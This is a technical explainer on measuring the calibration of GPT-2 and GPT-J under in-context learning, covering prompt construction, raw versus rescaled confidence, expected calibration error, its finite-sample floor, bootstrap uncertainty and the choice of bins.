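# Measuring the calibration of GPT-2 and GPT-J as the number of demonstrations in the prompt grows

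## Background: two small language models, prompts with examples, and calibration

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021) are two such models. Neither has a built-in function for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but a user can get either model to do this with a prompt that contains a few labeled reviews followed by a new, unlabeled one. The model's answer is the label with the higher probability of coming next, and that probability serves as the model's confidence in the answer.

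Calibration is how closely these confidences match the fraction of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The number of labelled examples in the prompt, k, affects both accuracy and confidence, but not necessarily by the same amount, so a model can be well calibrated at one k and badly calibrated at another.

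### The two models

In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues described four versions of one design in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and used the name GPT-2 only for the largest, which has about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But the *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, a public repository of model files, now offers the smallest version, which has 12 layers. The calibration measurements use this smallest version.

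Published parameter counts for the smallest GPT-2 model differ. Radford and colleagues gave 117 million, but OpenAI, which built the model, later called that count an error and corrected it to 124 million. *NOISYICL* (Zhao, Sakai and Inoue, 2024), the main study of calibration in GPT-2 and GPT-J, gives 137 million. This higher count probably includes stored values that training never changes. A stored copy of the model can include, for each of the 12 layers, a table of 1,024 by 1,024 entries that hides later tokens from earlier ones, and these tables add up to 12.6 million numbers.

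Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released GPT-J in 2021. Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B* page lists 6,053,381,344 parameters in 28 layers, so GPT-J is more than forty times the size of the small GPT-2. It splits text into tokens in the same way, but it learned from the Pile, an 825 GB text collection from the research group EleutherAI, while GPT-2 learned from 40 GB of web pages. The difference shows on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the published accuracies are 46% for the small GPT-2 and 69.7% for GPT-J. The true gap is probably wider, because Radford and colleagues filtered GPT-2's guesses, which raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy by about ten points.

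GPT-2 and GPT-J are both base models. They were trained only to predict the next token, with no later training on instructions or human preferences. Hugging Face warns GPT-J users that the most likely next token is often not the accurate one. The probability a base model gives to "Positive" is its estimate of how likely that word is to come next in a document that begins like the prompt. Measuring calibration tests whether this number also works as the probability that the answer is right.

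The models also differ in their context window, the amount of text they can take in at once, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-J. With sixteen labelled examples and the new case, a prompt contains seventeen texts, which can average about 60 tokens each in GPT-2 and 120 in GPT-J. That is enough for a one-line review but not a long paragraph. Zhao, Sakai and Inoue left out some of their runs with eight and sixteen examples because the prompts were too long.

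### Learning a task from the prompt

A labelled example placed in the prompt is a demonstration, and performing a task from demonstrations, with no change to the model's parameters, is in-context learning. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, illustrate it with a sentiment task. With no demonstrations (k = 0, or zero-shot), the prompt holds only the new case, the query:

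```
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

With two demonstrations (k = 2) it becomes:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

In both cases the prompt ends where a label should come. The experimenter compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token and takes the more probable one as the prediction. At k = 0, only the word "Sentiment" hints at what kind of answer belongs there, and much of the probability may go to words that are not labels. The two demonstrations show which words count as labels and where they go. They also introduce arbitrary details, such as which label comes last.

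It is not obvious that a next-token predictor should be able to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Radford and colleagues argued that ordinary web text already contains tasks, such as an English phrase followed by its French translation, and that a large enough model would learn to do them because this helps it predict the text. On most tasks, they tested the idea without demonstrations of the modern kind. The small GPT-2 was the weakest of their four models, so there is little reason to expect it to be a good in-context learner, but its confidences can still be worth measuring.

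Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicts. Suppose that after the two-shot prompt, "Positive" gets 0.45, "Negative" gets 0.15, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.40. The model predicts "Positive", with a confidence of 0.45 if we use the raw probability, or 0.75 if we rescale the probabilities of the two label words to add up to 1. Rescaling doesn't change the prediction, but it changes how confidence compares with accuracy, so a reported confidence is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was rescaled.

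### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for perfect calibration that most later work uses:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the share of correct predictions among those made with confidence p is p. If a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 and 80 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 65 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and if 92 are correct, it is underconfident by 12. A model can be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, so a single label for the whole model may hide errors in both directions.

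Guo and colleagues point out that this condition can't be checked exactly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and few predictions share the same value. Experimenters therefore group predictions with similar confidences and average the gaps between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

Calibration is defined over a population of cases, not for a single answer, and a model can be calibrated on one population but not on another. For this purpose, GPT-J on film reviews and GPT-J on financial news count as two different predictors, as do GPT-J with one demonstration and GPT-J with eight.

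Good calibration does not require high accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on the same 100-class task, a 5-layer network designed in 1998 and a 110-layer network designed in 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence matched its lower accuracy. Similarly, with four demonstrations on SST-2, a film-review task, GPT-2 was much less accurate than GPT-J but had lower calibration error.

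A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. The model that always reports 0.7 therefore scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

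A model can also rank its answers perfectly but be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that is right half the time, with confidence 0.99 on every correct answer and 0.95 on every wrong one, has an AUROC of 1 but is overconfident by 47 percentage points on average. Raising or lowering all confidences by the same amount changes calibration but not the ranking.

In-context learning can come close to the extreme case of the constant model. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrate to Discriminate*, found that language models working from prompts gave correct and incorrect predictions the same level of confidence, a fault that ECE does not capture well. GPT-2 could therefore have a low ECE at some k even if its confidences carried almost no information about which answers were correct.

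### Two meanings of one word

Many papers on few-shot "calibration" study a model's bias toward some labels regardless of the query, and never compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues popularized this use of the word. They replaced the review in the two-shot prompt above with the string "N/A", which has no sentiment. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3, OpenAI's larger successor to GPT-2, gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that label received on the empty input. Suppose a real review then gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives scores of 0.97 and 1.05, so the prediction flips to "Negative". They judged the method by accuracy, and it raised average accuracy across tasks by up to 30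 percentage points. In a footnote, they compare the method to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish its goal from statistical calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy.

Later papers did not always repeat the footnote. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* that earlier few-shot work used "calibration" to mean improving task accuracy, whereas they study uncertainty. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) still uses the older sense, for estimating and removing label preferences. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing computer faults, uses two such methods and notes that its own diagnostic, the share of cases predicted positive, does not measure probabilistic calibration.

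"Bias correction" is a better name for removing label preferences, because "calibration" can then refer only to the match between confidence and accuracy. A model can have either problem without the other. For example, a model might make 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, half of them "Positive" and half "Negative". If 35 of the 50 "Positive" predictions and 45 of the 50 "Negative" ones are right, the total is 80 and the condition of Guo and colleagues holds exactly. Yet the model is overconfident when it answers "Positive" and underconfident when it answers "Negative". It would fail the stricter definition that Zhang and colleagues also give, canonical calibration, which requires the probability of every label to be right. Another model might favour neither label, be right 70% of the time on each, and always report a confidence of 0.95. Bias correction would not reduce its overconfidence,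 because it has no label preference to remove.

Label bias and poorly calibrated confidence are related in practice, because a strong preference for one label can produce many confident mistakes. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) describes the aim as matching the model's label probabilities to the true ones, which would fix both problems, but observes that existing methods mostly correct the model's prior bias towards each label. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether such a correction also improves the model's confidences, so these have to be measured separately.

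Zhao, Sakai and Inoue measured both label preference and the faithfulness of confidence. For label preference, they gave GPT-2 and GPT-J demonstrations followed by an empty query and computed how evenly the probability spread over the labels. For the faithfulness of confidence, they used ECE. They call both "calibration", so readers need to check which quantity each claim refers to.

### Why measure old models

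GPT-2 and GPT-J are far behind current systems, and there is little reason to use either to classify reviews today. They are still convenient to study because anyone can download the weights and read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, for any number of demonstrations k. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues used GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which gave them only output probabilities, so they had to fit their correction to those. The Hugging Face copy of the small GPT-2 was still downloaded about ten million times a month in 2026.

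GPT-2 and GPT-J also take little compute to run. Two models, twelve datasets and six values of k (0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) make up to 144 combinations, and Zhao, Sakai and Inoue repeated each experiment ten times. Results at small k vary a lot with the choice of demonstrations, so repeating the experiments this many times is more useful than running a better model once.

The third reason is that no later training has altered their probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why a base model might be calibrated. Training penalises a model more when it gave a lower probability to the token that came next. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, lowering those confidences would be an easy way to reduce the penalty, so long training should already have done it. This argument applies to text like the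 training text, and a prompt made of "Input" and "Label" lines is unusual. Training may also fail to make improvements in a 12-layer network that it would make in a larger one. The argument is therefore a reason to expect some calibration from GPT-2, but it doesn't guarantee it.

Chat models complicate the measurement of calibration. Zhang and colleagues found that Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA2-Chat, which are LLaMA models with further training, were more accurate but less well calibrated than their base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a second problem, which is that chat models tend to open a reply with "Certainly" or "Sure", so the first token's probabilities carry little information about the label. GPT-2 and GPT-J have had no chat training, so it cannot confound the effect of adding demonstrations.

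A result on GPT-2 and GPT-J does not by itself show how other models behave, and developers of newer models have published little to compare it with. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

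## Building the prompts and obtaining a confidence

Each choice in building a prompt and reading a confidence from it can change that confidence, even when the model, the query and k stay the same.

### One query, step by step

The experimenter first chooses a template, the fixed text that surrounds each case. In the film-review example above, the template puts "Input:" before the review and "Sentiment:" before the label. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues wrote 14 more templates for the same task, including question-and-answer formats and imitation web pages. With GPT-3, some templates gave higher average accuracy than others, so a result from one template may not hold for another. To account for this, *Mind Your Format* (2024) draws ten random templates for each of three sets of demonstrations and reports the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the 30 runs. A calibration study can report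 ECE in the same way.

The simplest choice of label words is one single-token word per class. In the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-J share, a word with a space in front of it is a different token from the same word without one. After a prompt that ends in "Sentiment:", the likely next token is the version with the space. An experimenter who looks up the other version will probably find a probability near zero and may wrongly conclude that the model cannot do the task.

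The experimenter then samples the k demonstrations from a training set that doesn't include the queries.

One run of the model on the finished prompt gives a score z for each of about 50,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u), with the sum over every token u in the vocabulary.

The prediction and its confidence both come from these probabilities, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. The procedure is deterministic for a given prompt.

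### Raw and rescaled confidence

Rescaling divides each label's raw probability by m, the total probability of the label words.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.06 to "positive" and 0.02 to "negative". It predicts "positive", with a raw confidence of 0.06 and a rescaled confidence of 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. If the model is right on 65% of queries like this one, it is underconfident by 59 percentage points on the raw measure and overconfident by 10 on the rescaled one.

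Now suppose that one demonstration makes both label words ten times as likely:

| | "positive" | "negative" | other tokens | raw confidence | rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| k = 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The model still gives "positive" three times the probability of the other label, so its rescaled confidence stays the same while its raw confidence rises from 0.06 to 0.60. If accuracy also stays at 65%, a plot of raw confidence against k would show severe underconfidence almost disappearing, while a plot of rescaled confidence would show no change.

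Raw confidence is the model's probability that "positive" is the next token. Rescaled confidence is that probability given that the next token is one of the label words. Since the experimenter only lets the model choose between label words, rescaled confidence is the fairer one to compare with accuracy.

But the rescaled confidence has two drawbacks. First, it can't fall below 1 divided by the number of labels. On a two-label task it is always at least 0.5, so a model that is right 45% of the time will be measured as overconfident whatever its probabilities are. Second, it doesn't show how little probability the label words had before rescaling. In the k = 0 row above, the confidence is 0.75, although the label words had only 8% of the total probability.

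Some of the missing probability may go to synonyms of the label words. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, which lowers the raw probability of the one on the list of allowed answers. For a film review, "good" and "great" could take probability from "positive".

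Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a simple test for whether this could have changed the prediction. It could not if

1 − m < p(top label) − p(second label),

because then even handing all the missing probability to the second label would leave it behind. The k = 1 row passes, since 0.20 is less than 0.40. The k = 0 row fails, since 0.92 is far more than 0.04, so a different choice of label words might have given a different answer. The best practice is probably to compute calibration from rescaled confidence and to report the average m at each k next to it.

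Published studies differ on whether they rescale the label probabilities to sum to one. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues do. Zhao, Sakai and Inoue take confidence from the probability vector "on the label space", which suggests that they do too. Zhang and colleagues define confidence as the largest answer-token probability, and their figures show that at least some of these probabilities are not rescaled.

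### What the first demonstration does to raw confidence

Zhang and colleagues measured the mean confidence of LLaMA-30B, a base model from Meta, on three tasks: sorting news into four topics (AGNews), deciding whether a statement follows from a passage (CB, three labels), and sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia).

| Task | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
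| AGNews | 0.214 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.865 |
| CB | 0.193 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
| DBPedia | 0.078 | 0.578 | 0.705 | 0.671 |

On AGNews, the first demonstration raised mean confidence by 0.607, and the next seven together added 0.044. The AGNews figure of 0.214 must be raw, because confidence rescaled over four labels can't be below 0.25. The 0.193 on CB must also be raw, because the rescaled minimum there is 0.333.

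The entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread, supports the same conclusion. On AGNews, it fell from 3.92 to 0.65 when the first demonstration was added. A distribution over only the four labels has an entropy of at most 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, so at k = 0 the model was spreading probability over many other tokens.

This accounts for only part of the rise in confidence. Accuracy on AGNews went from 37% to 83% with the first demonstration, and a model that performs the task better may also favour one label more strongly over the others. Mean raw confidence combines the two effects, and measuring m separates them.

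Wiegreffe and colleagues measured m in six models on multiple-choice questions. On the MMLU exam questions, m rose sharply in all six after a single demonstration that listed the answer choices, while accuracy stayed fairly flat as demonstrations were added. For two of the base models, the 30-billion-parameter OPT and the GPT-3 version closest in size to GPT-J, prompts that put more probability on the answer choices tended to give lower accuracy. So a large jump in raw confidence at k = 1 doesn't show that the model has become better at the task. Each question in these experiments had its own answer choices, and Wiegreffe and colleagues note that demonstrations may have a larger effect when all queries share the same labels, as in film-review classification.

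The template can produce much of this jump without any demonstrations. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the MMLU answer choices but not the question, the average m was 67%, compared with 0% when they showed neither. Raw confidence will therefore differ less between k = 0 and k = 1 if the template lists the labels.

The CB results also show the problem with leaving unclear which confidence a paper uses. At k = 0, LLaMA-30B had a mean confidence of 0.193 and an accuracy of 0.500, a gap of 0.307. ECE can't be smaller than this gap, because it averages absolute values, which keeps positive and negative gaps from canceling. Yet Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.069 in one table and 0.143 in another. Neither can come from the confidences in the table above, though they may come from rescaled ones.

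### Labels of several tokens

Reading one next-token distribution is enough only if every label starts with a different token. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) give an example where this fails in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, with the labels card_arrived, card_declined, card_in_transit and cash_transferred. The first three start with the token "card", so the first token doesn't distinguish them.

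One solution is to multiply the probabilities of a label's tokens, as Wiegreffe and colleagues do:

p(card_in_transit) = p(card) × p(_in, given card) × p(_transit, given card_in).

This tends to penalize long labels, because each extra token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1. It also fails when one label is the beginning of another, such as "hate" and "hate speech". The probability of "hate" then includes the probability of "hate speech", so the label probabilities can add up to more than 1. Counting the line break after each label as part of the label fixes this.

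Dhar and colleagues, who introduce a correction method called CalibFormer, instead arrange the labels in a tree, or trie. The tree first branches into "card" and "cash", and "card" then branches into "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in". They run the model once at each branching point, keep only the tokens that continue a label, and rescale those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. After "card_in" the only possible continuation is "_transit", so it gets probability 1. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives label probabilities that add up to 1.

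Rescaling at every branch can give different probabilities, and even a different prediction, from multiplying the raw probabilities and rescaling once at the end. Suppose "card" gets 0.3 and "cash" gets 0.1. The three continuations of "card" get 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. "_transit" gets 0.5 after "card_in", and "_transferred" gets 0.6 after "cash".

| Label | rescaled at each branch | multiplied, then rescaled |
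|---|---|---|
| card_arrived | 0.375 | 0.085 |
| card_declined | 0.188 | 0.043 |
| card_in_transit | 0.188 | 0.021 |
| cash_transferred | 0.250 | 0.851 |

The trie method predicts card_arrived with a confidence of 0.375. The other method, which multiplies the raw probabilities, predicts cash_transferred with a confidence of 0.851. They differ because 96% of the probability after "card" goes to words that don't continue any label, and the trie method discards this information when it rescales at each branch.

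The trie also takes more compute. Dhar and colleagues used ten random seeds for most tasks with open-weight models, but only five for a task with 60 labels, because scoring multi-token labels took so much compute. For GPT-2 and GPT-J, it is easier to choose single-token label words.

### Designing a sweep over k

A sweep repeats the experiment at several values of k, the number of demonstrations. Ideally, nothing else would change, but other factors tend to change with k.

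Every k should use the same queries. Otherwise, some of the difference between k = 2 and k = 4 will come from one set of queries being harder than the other.

**Nested or fresh demonstrations.** Wiegreffe and colleagues fixed a set of eight demonstrations and used the first k of them for every query. The prompt for k = 4 contains the prompt for k = 2, so any change comes from the two added demonstrations. However, one odd demonstration near the start affects every later point on the curve, so the experiment needs several such sets. Zhang and colleagues, like Zhao, Sakai and Inoue, drew new demonstrations for each query. This covers many more prompts, but pooling the predictions to compute ECE can hide errors.

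Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 on every query, and is right 90% of the time with prompt A and 70% of the time with prompt B. Each prompt has an ECE of 0.10. If we pool equal numbers of predictions from the two prompts, the accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero. The pooled ECE is correct for a user who gets a random prompt each time, but misleading for someone who picks one prompt and keeps using it, as most people would with a classifier.

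**Balanced or random labels.** Zhao, Wallace and colleagues did not balance the labels of their demonstrations. If labels are random and equally common, the probability that a two-label prompt contains only one of them is 2^(1−k), which is 1 at k = 1, 1/2 at k = 2, 1/8 at k = 4 and 1/128 at k = 8. With four labels, only 9% of prompts contain all of them at k = 4, compared with 62% at k = 8. A change in confidence between k = 1 and k = 8 may therefore come partly from the prompt containing every label, rather than from the number of demonstrations.

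Balancing removes this problem from k = 2 upward on a two-label task. At k = 1, an experimenter can at best use each label equally often across runs. But balancing misrepresents how common the labels are if the test set is lopsided, as in one hate-speech dataset of Zhao, Sakai and Inoue, where 87% of cases have the same label.

**Random or similar demonstrations.** Dhar and colleagues tried picking demonstrations at random and picking the ones most similar to the query. For Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small chat model from Microsoft, average calibration error before any correction was 25.7% with random demonstrations and 18.3% with similar ones. But on one set of Amazon reviews, the error was higher with similar demonstrations (17.1%) than with random ones (15.3%). Random selection is better for isolating the effect of k. Selecting by similarity adds the closest matches first, so each further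 demonstration resembles the query less.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues changed only the order of four SST-2 demonstrations, and the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. In another case, swapping two demonstrations lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Adding demonstrations did not reliably help, and the spread was still large at k = 16. On the multiple-choice tasks of Wiegreffe and colleagues, however, the choice of demonstrations generally made a negligible difference. The number of runs a study needs therefore depends on the task, and a pilot with a few orders and a few sets of demonstrations is a way to estimate it with little compute.

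At k = 0 there are no demonstrations to vary, so tables usually show a standard deviation of zero. The zero-shot figure is still uncertain, because it depends on the template and on which queries are in the test set.

Prompts with more demonstrations are also longer. To control for length, Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on SST-2 with a single demonstration repeated instead of new ones added. Accuracy was 74.0% and ECE 0.098 with one demonstration, 95.4% and 0.064 with eight different demonstrations, and 82.0% and 0.111 with the same demonstration repeated. Repetition produced some of the gain in accuracy but no gain in calibration, so the improvement in calibration at k = 8 seems to need varied demonstrations and not just a longer prompt.

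### When the prompt no longer fits

Long texts fill the context window at high k, and every way of handling this affects comparisons across k. Cutting off the start of the prompt removes demonstrations, so a prompt labelled k = 16 may contain only eleven. Leaving out long queries changes the test set at high k. Leaving out whole datasets, as Zhao, Sakai and Inoue did, means averages at different k cover different tasks.

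Leaving out datasets whose prompts are too long can change the mean ECE, as it did for GPT-J. Without any correction, GPT-J's mean ECE was 25.49% over twelve datasets at k = 0 and 26.77% over ten at k = 16, where prompts for MRPC (paraphrase detection) and Ethos (hate speech) were too long. Almost all of this 1.28-point rise came from dropping those two datasets, on which GPT-J had below-average error at k = 0. Over the ten datasets with results at both values of k, the mean rose by only 0.02 points, from 26.75% to 26.77%.

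The safest approach is to use the same datasets and queries at every k, keeping only those whose prompts fit in the context window at the largest k. This limits the conclusions to short texts, but it makes the points on the curve comparable.

### What a report needs to state

Readers can interpret a reported confidence only if they know:

- the exact model version and template, including spaces and line breaks, and whether the template lists the labels;
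- the label words, how the model splits them into tokens, and the scoring method for labels of several tokens;
- whether confidence is raw or rescaled, and the average total probability of the label words at each k;
- where the demonstrations come from, how the experimenter selects and orders them, whether they are nested or fresh, and whether their labels are balanced;
- the number of queries, demonstration sets and orders, and whether ECE is an average over prompts or comes from pooled predictions;
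- which datasets and queries each k covers, and what happens to prompts that are too long.

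## Computing calibration error and its uncertainty

Expected calibration error (ECE) is easy to compute once every prediction has a confidence and is marked right or wrong. It is harder to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a finite test set. The size of this spurious error depends on the number of queries, the bins and the spread of the confidences, which can change with the number of demonstrations, k.

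### The formula on 100 predictions

Naeini and colleagues introduced ECE in 2015, and Guo and colleagues used it in their 2017 comparison of image classifiers. The n predictions go into bins by confidence. If bin b holds n_b predictions, with mean confidence conf(b) and accuracy acc(b), then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, with the sum over all bins.

Suppose 100 predictions fall into three bins:

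| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence − accuracy | Weighted by share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 | +0.045 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.70 | +0.26 | +0.130 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.185. Mean confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.815 and accuracy is 0.63, so the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is also 0.185.

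If the accuracy of the first bin rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the model becomes underconfident there by 0.20, and the bin contributes 0.040 to ECE and −0.040 to the signed gap. ECE becomes 0.215 and the signed gap becomes 0.135. The model is now worse by ECE, even though it gets more answers right and is less overconfident overall.

### Getting the direction from two numbers

Write w_b for a bin's share of the predictions and g_b for its confidence minus its accuracy. The signed gap is Σ w_b g_b and ECE is Σ w_b |g_b|. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

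|signed gap| ≤ ECE,

whatever the bins. The two are equal in size only if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident.

An ECE of 0.185 therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident, underconfident or some of each. The reader can work this out if the signed gap is also reported. The overconfident bins contribute (ECE + signed gap) / 2 to the ECE, and the underconfident bins contribute (ECE − signed gap) / 2. In the second version of the example, these contributions are 0.175 and 0.040. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact calibration error of a two-class model splits in the same way, without bins, and estimates each part separately.

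### The finite-sample floor

A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at confidence 0.75 will rarely get exactly 75 of them right. ECE counts the difference as error, whether the number of correct answers is above or below 75.

The size of this effect follows from the binomial distribution. If every answer in a bin has probability p of being right, the bin's accuracy has a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p) / n_b). A roughly normal quantity lies on average sqrt(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. Multiplying by the bin's weight gives its expected contribution to ECE:

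(n_b / n) × sqrt(2p(1 − p) / (π n_b)) = sqrt(2 n_b p(1 − p) / π) / n.

Zhao, Sakai and Inoue used test sets of 512 examples for GPT-2 and GPT-J. If 512 predictions are spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1, the floor is about 3.1%, of which the lowest bin contributes 0.78 percentage points and the highest 0.34. The floor would be 7.1% with 100 predictions and 1.6% with 2,048. With 512 predictions and ten bins over the same range, it would be 4.4%.

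The floor also depends on how spread out the confidences are. If all 512 predictions had a confidence of 0.75, they would share one bin and the floor would be only 1.5%. Each k therefore needs a separate floor, because GPT-2's ECE can change if its confidences bunch together at one k and spread out at another, even when its calibration stays the same.

A short simulation gives the floor without the normal approximation. Each run keeps the model's actual confidences, marks each answer right at random with probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE with the same bins. The floor is the mean ECE over a thousand runs. A measured ECE above 95% of the simulated values is evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

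Some published ECE values are too low to pass this test. GPT-2's ECE on SST-2 with four demonstrations was 1.89%, at an accuracy near 60%. A perfectly calibrated model with all 512 predictions in one bin, at a confidence of 0.6, would have an average ECE of 1.7%.

Subtracting the floor from every ECE overcorrects when the miscalibration is large. In the example above, the third bin's gap of 0.26 is four standard deviations. Noise makes the measured gap somewhat larger or smaller but almost never flips its sign, so the noise averages out over many samples. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed by simulation that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. They gave such a model the confidence distribution of a real image classifier, drew a million samples of 200 predictions each, and found that ECE with 15 bins was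 systematically large.

Because of this floor, less informative confidences can have a lower expected ECE. In the five-bin case, a model whose confidence on each query equals its true probability of being right has an expected ECE of 3.1%, but giving its average confidence of 0.75 every time would lower this to 1.5%. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) calls a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error, and shows that the usual binned squared error is not truthful because the predicted values decide the bins. The paper's alternative measure assigns predictions to bins by their position in the sequence. Picking a prompt or a k by lowest ECE may favour confidences that hardly vary, even though the language model does not adjust its confidences to lower ECE.

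### Uncertainty from queries and from demonstrations

A measured value would change with a different sample of queries, and also with different demonstrations. The bootstrap estimates both kinds of uncertainty by resampling the data. If the experiment runs the same demonstration sets on every query, the steps are:

1. Draw as many queries as the test set has, with replacement, and keep all the predictions for each drawn query together.
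2. Draw demonstration sets with replacement in the same way.
3. Recompute every measure at every k from the predictions that match both draws.
4. Repeat about a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

The second step is unnecessary when each query has fresh demonstrations. With only a handful of demonstration sets, it will probably understate the uncertainty. Using the same drawn queries at every k lets the experimenter directly compute an interval for the change from k = 2 to k = 4. This interval is usually narrower than the two separate ones suggest, because a query that is hard at one k tends to be hard at the other.

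A large calibration gap can still have a wide confidence interval. In the first version of the 100-prediction example, the signed gap of 0.185 has a standard error of 0.048, so its 95% interval is about 0.09 to 0.28. This is enough to show overconfidence but not to distinguish this k from another with a gap of 0.12.

The bootstrap is less suitable for ECE. Roelofs and colleagues note that resampling can estimate an estimator's variance but not its bias. Here it also adds to the bias, because the original sample deviates by chance from perfect calibration and each resample deviates again from that sample. For a calibrated model, this doubles the variance of every bin's gap, so the resampled ECEs centre on about 1.4 times the floor (4.4% instead of 3.1%) when the true value is zero. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides an alternative interval for the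 squared version of ECE, based on the estimator's approximately normal distribution in large samples.

**Repeated tries.** Zhao, Sakai and Inoue ran each query twice and repeated each experiment ten times. That makes up to 20 predictions per query, but they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Every try on a query has the same text and the same correct label. If a sarcastic review misleads GPT-J with one set of demonstrations, it will probably mislead it with another. If the errors of two tries on one query have correlation ρ, then m tries on each of n queries are worth about

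n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent predictions. With 512 queries, 20 tries and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,240 predictions are worth about 975. More tries could never bring this above 1,024, whereas more queries would.

The published standard deviations in Zhao, Sakai and Inoue's tables come from ten repeats on the same 512 test queries, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of queries. Averaging ECE over the repeats does not remove the floor, because each of the ten values is too high for the same reason. Pooling the predictions before computing ECE lowers the floor but can hide the errors of individual prompts, as with prompts A and B above.

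### Choosing the bins

Using too few bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.91 and are always right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 90% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence is off by 0.09 in each half. Splitting a bin never lowers ECE, for the same reason that ECE is at least as large as the signed gap.

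The two biases therefore work against each other, because wide bins hide error and small bins add noise. Roelofs and colleagues review two earlier papers on this, both from 2019. Kumar and colleagues showed that binned error is too low with unlimited data and rises with the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues found that results depend on the number of bins, how the bins are formed, and whether the gaps are squared. In their own simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) showed that their bound on the bias is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of n. For 512 predictions the cube root is 8, but this is a rough guide because the rule leaves a constant factor open.

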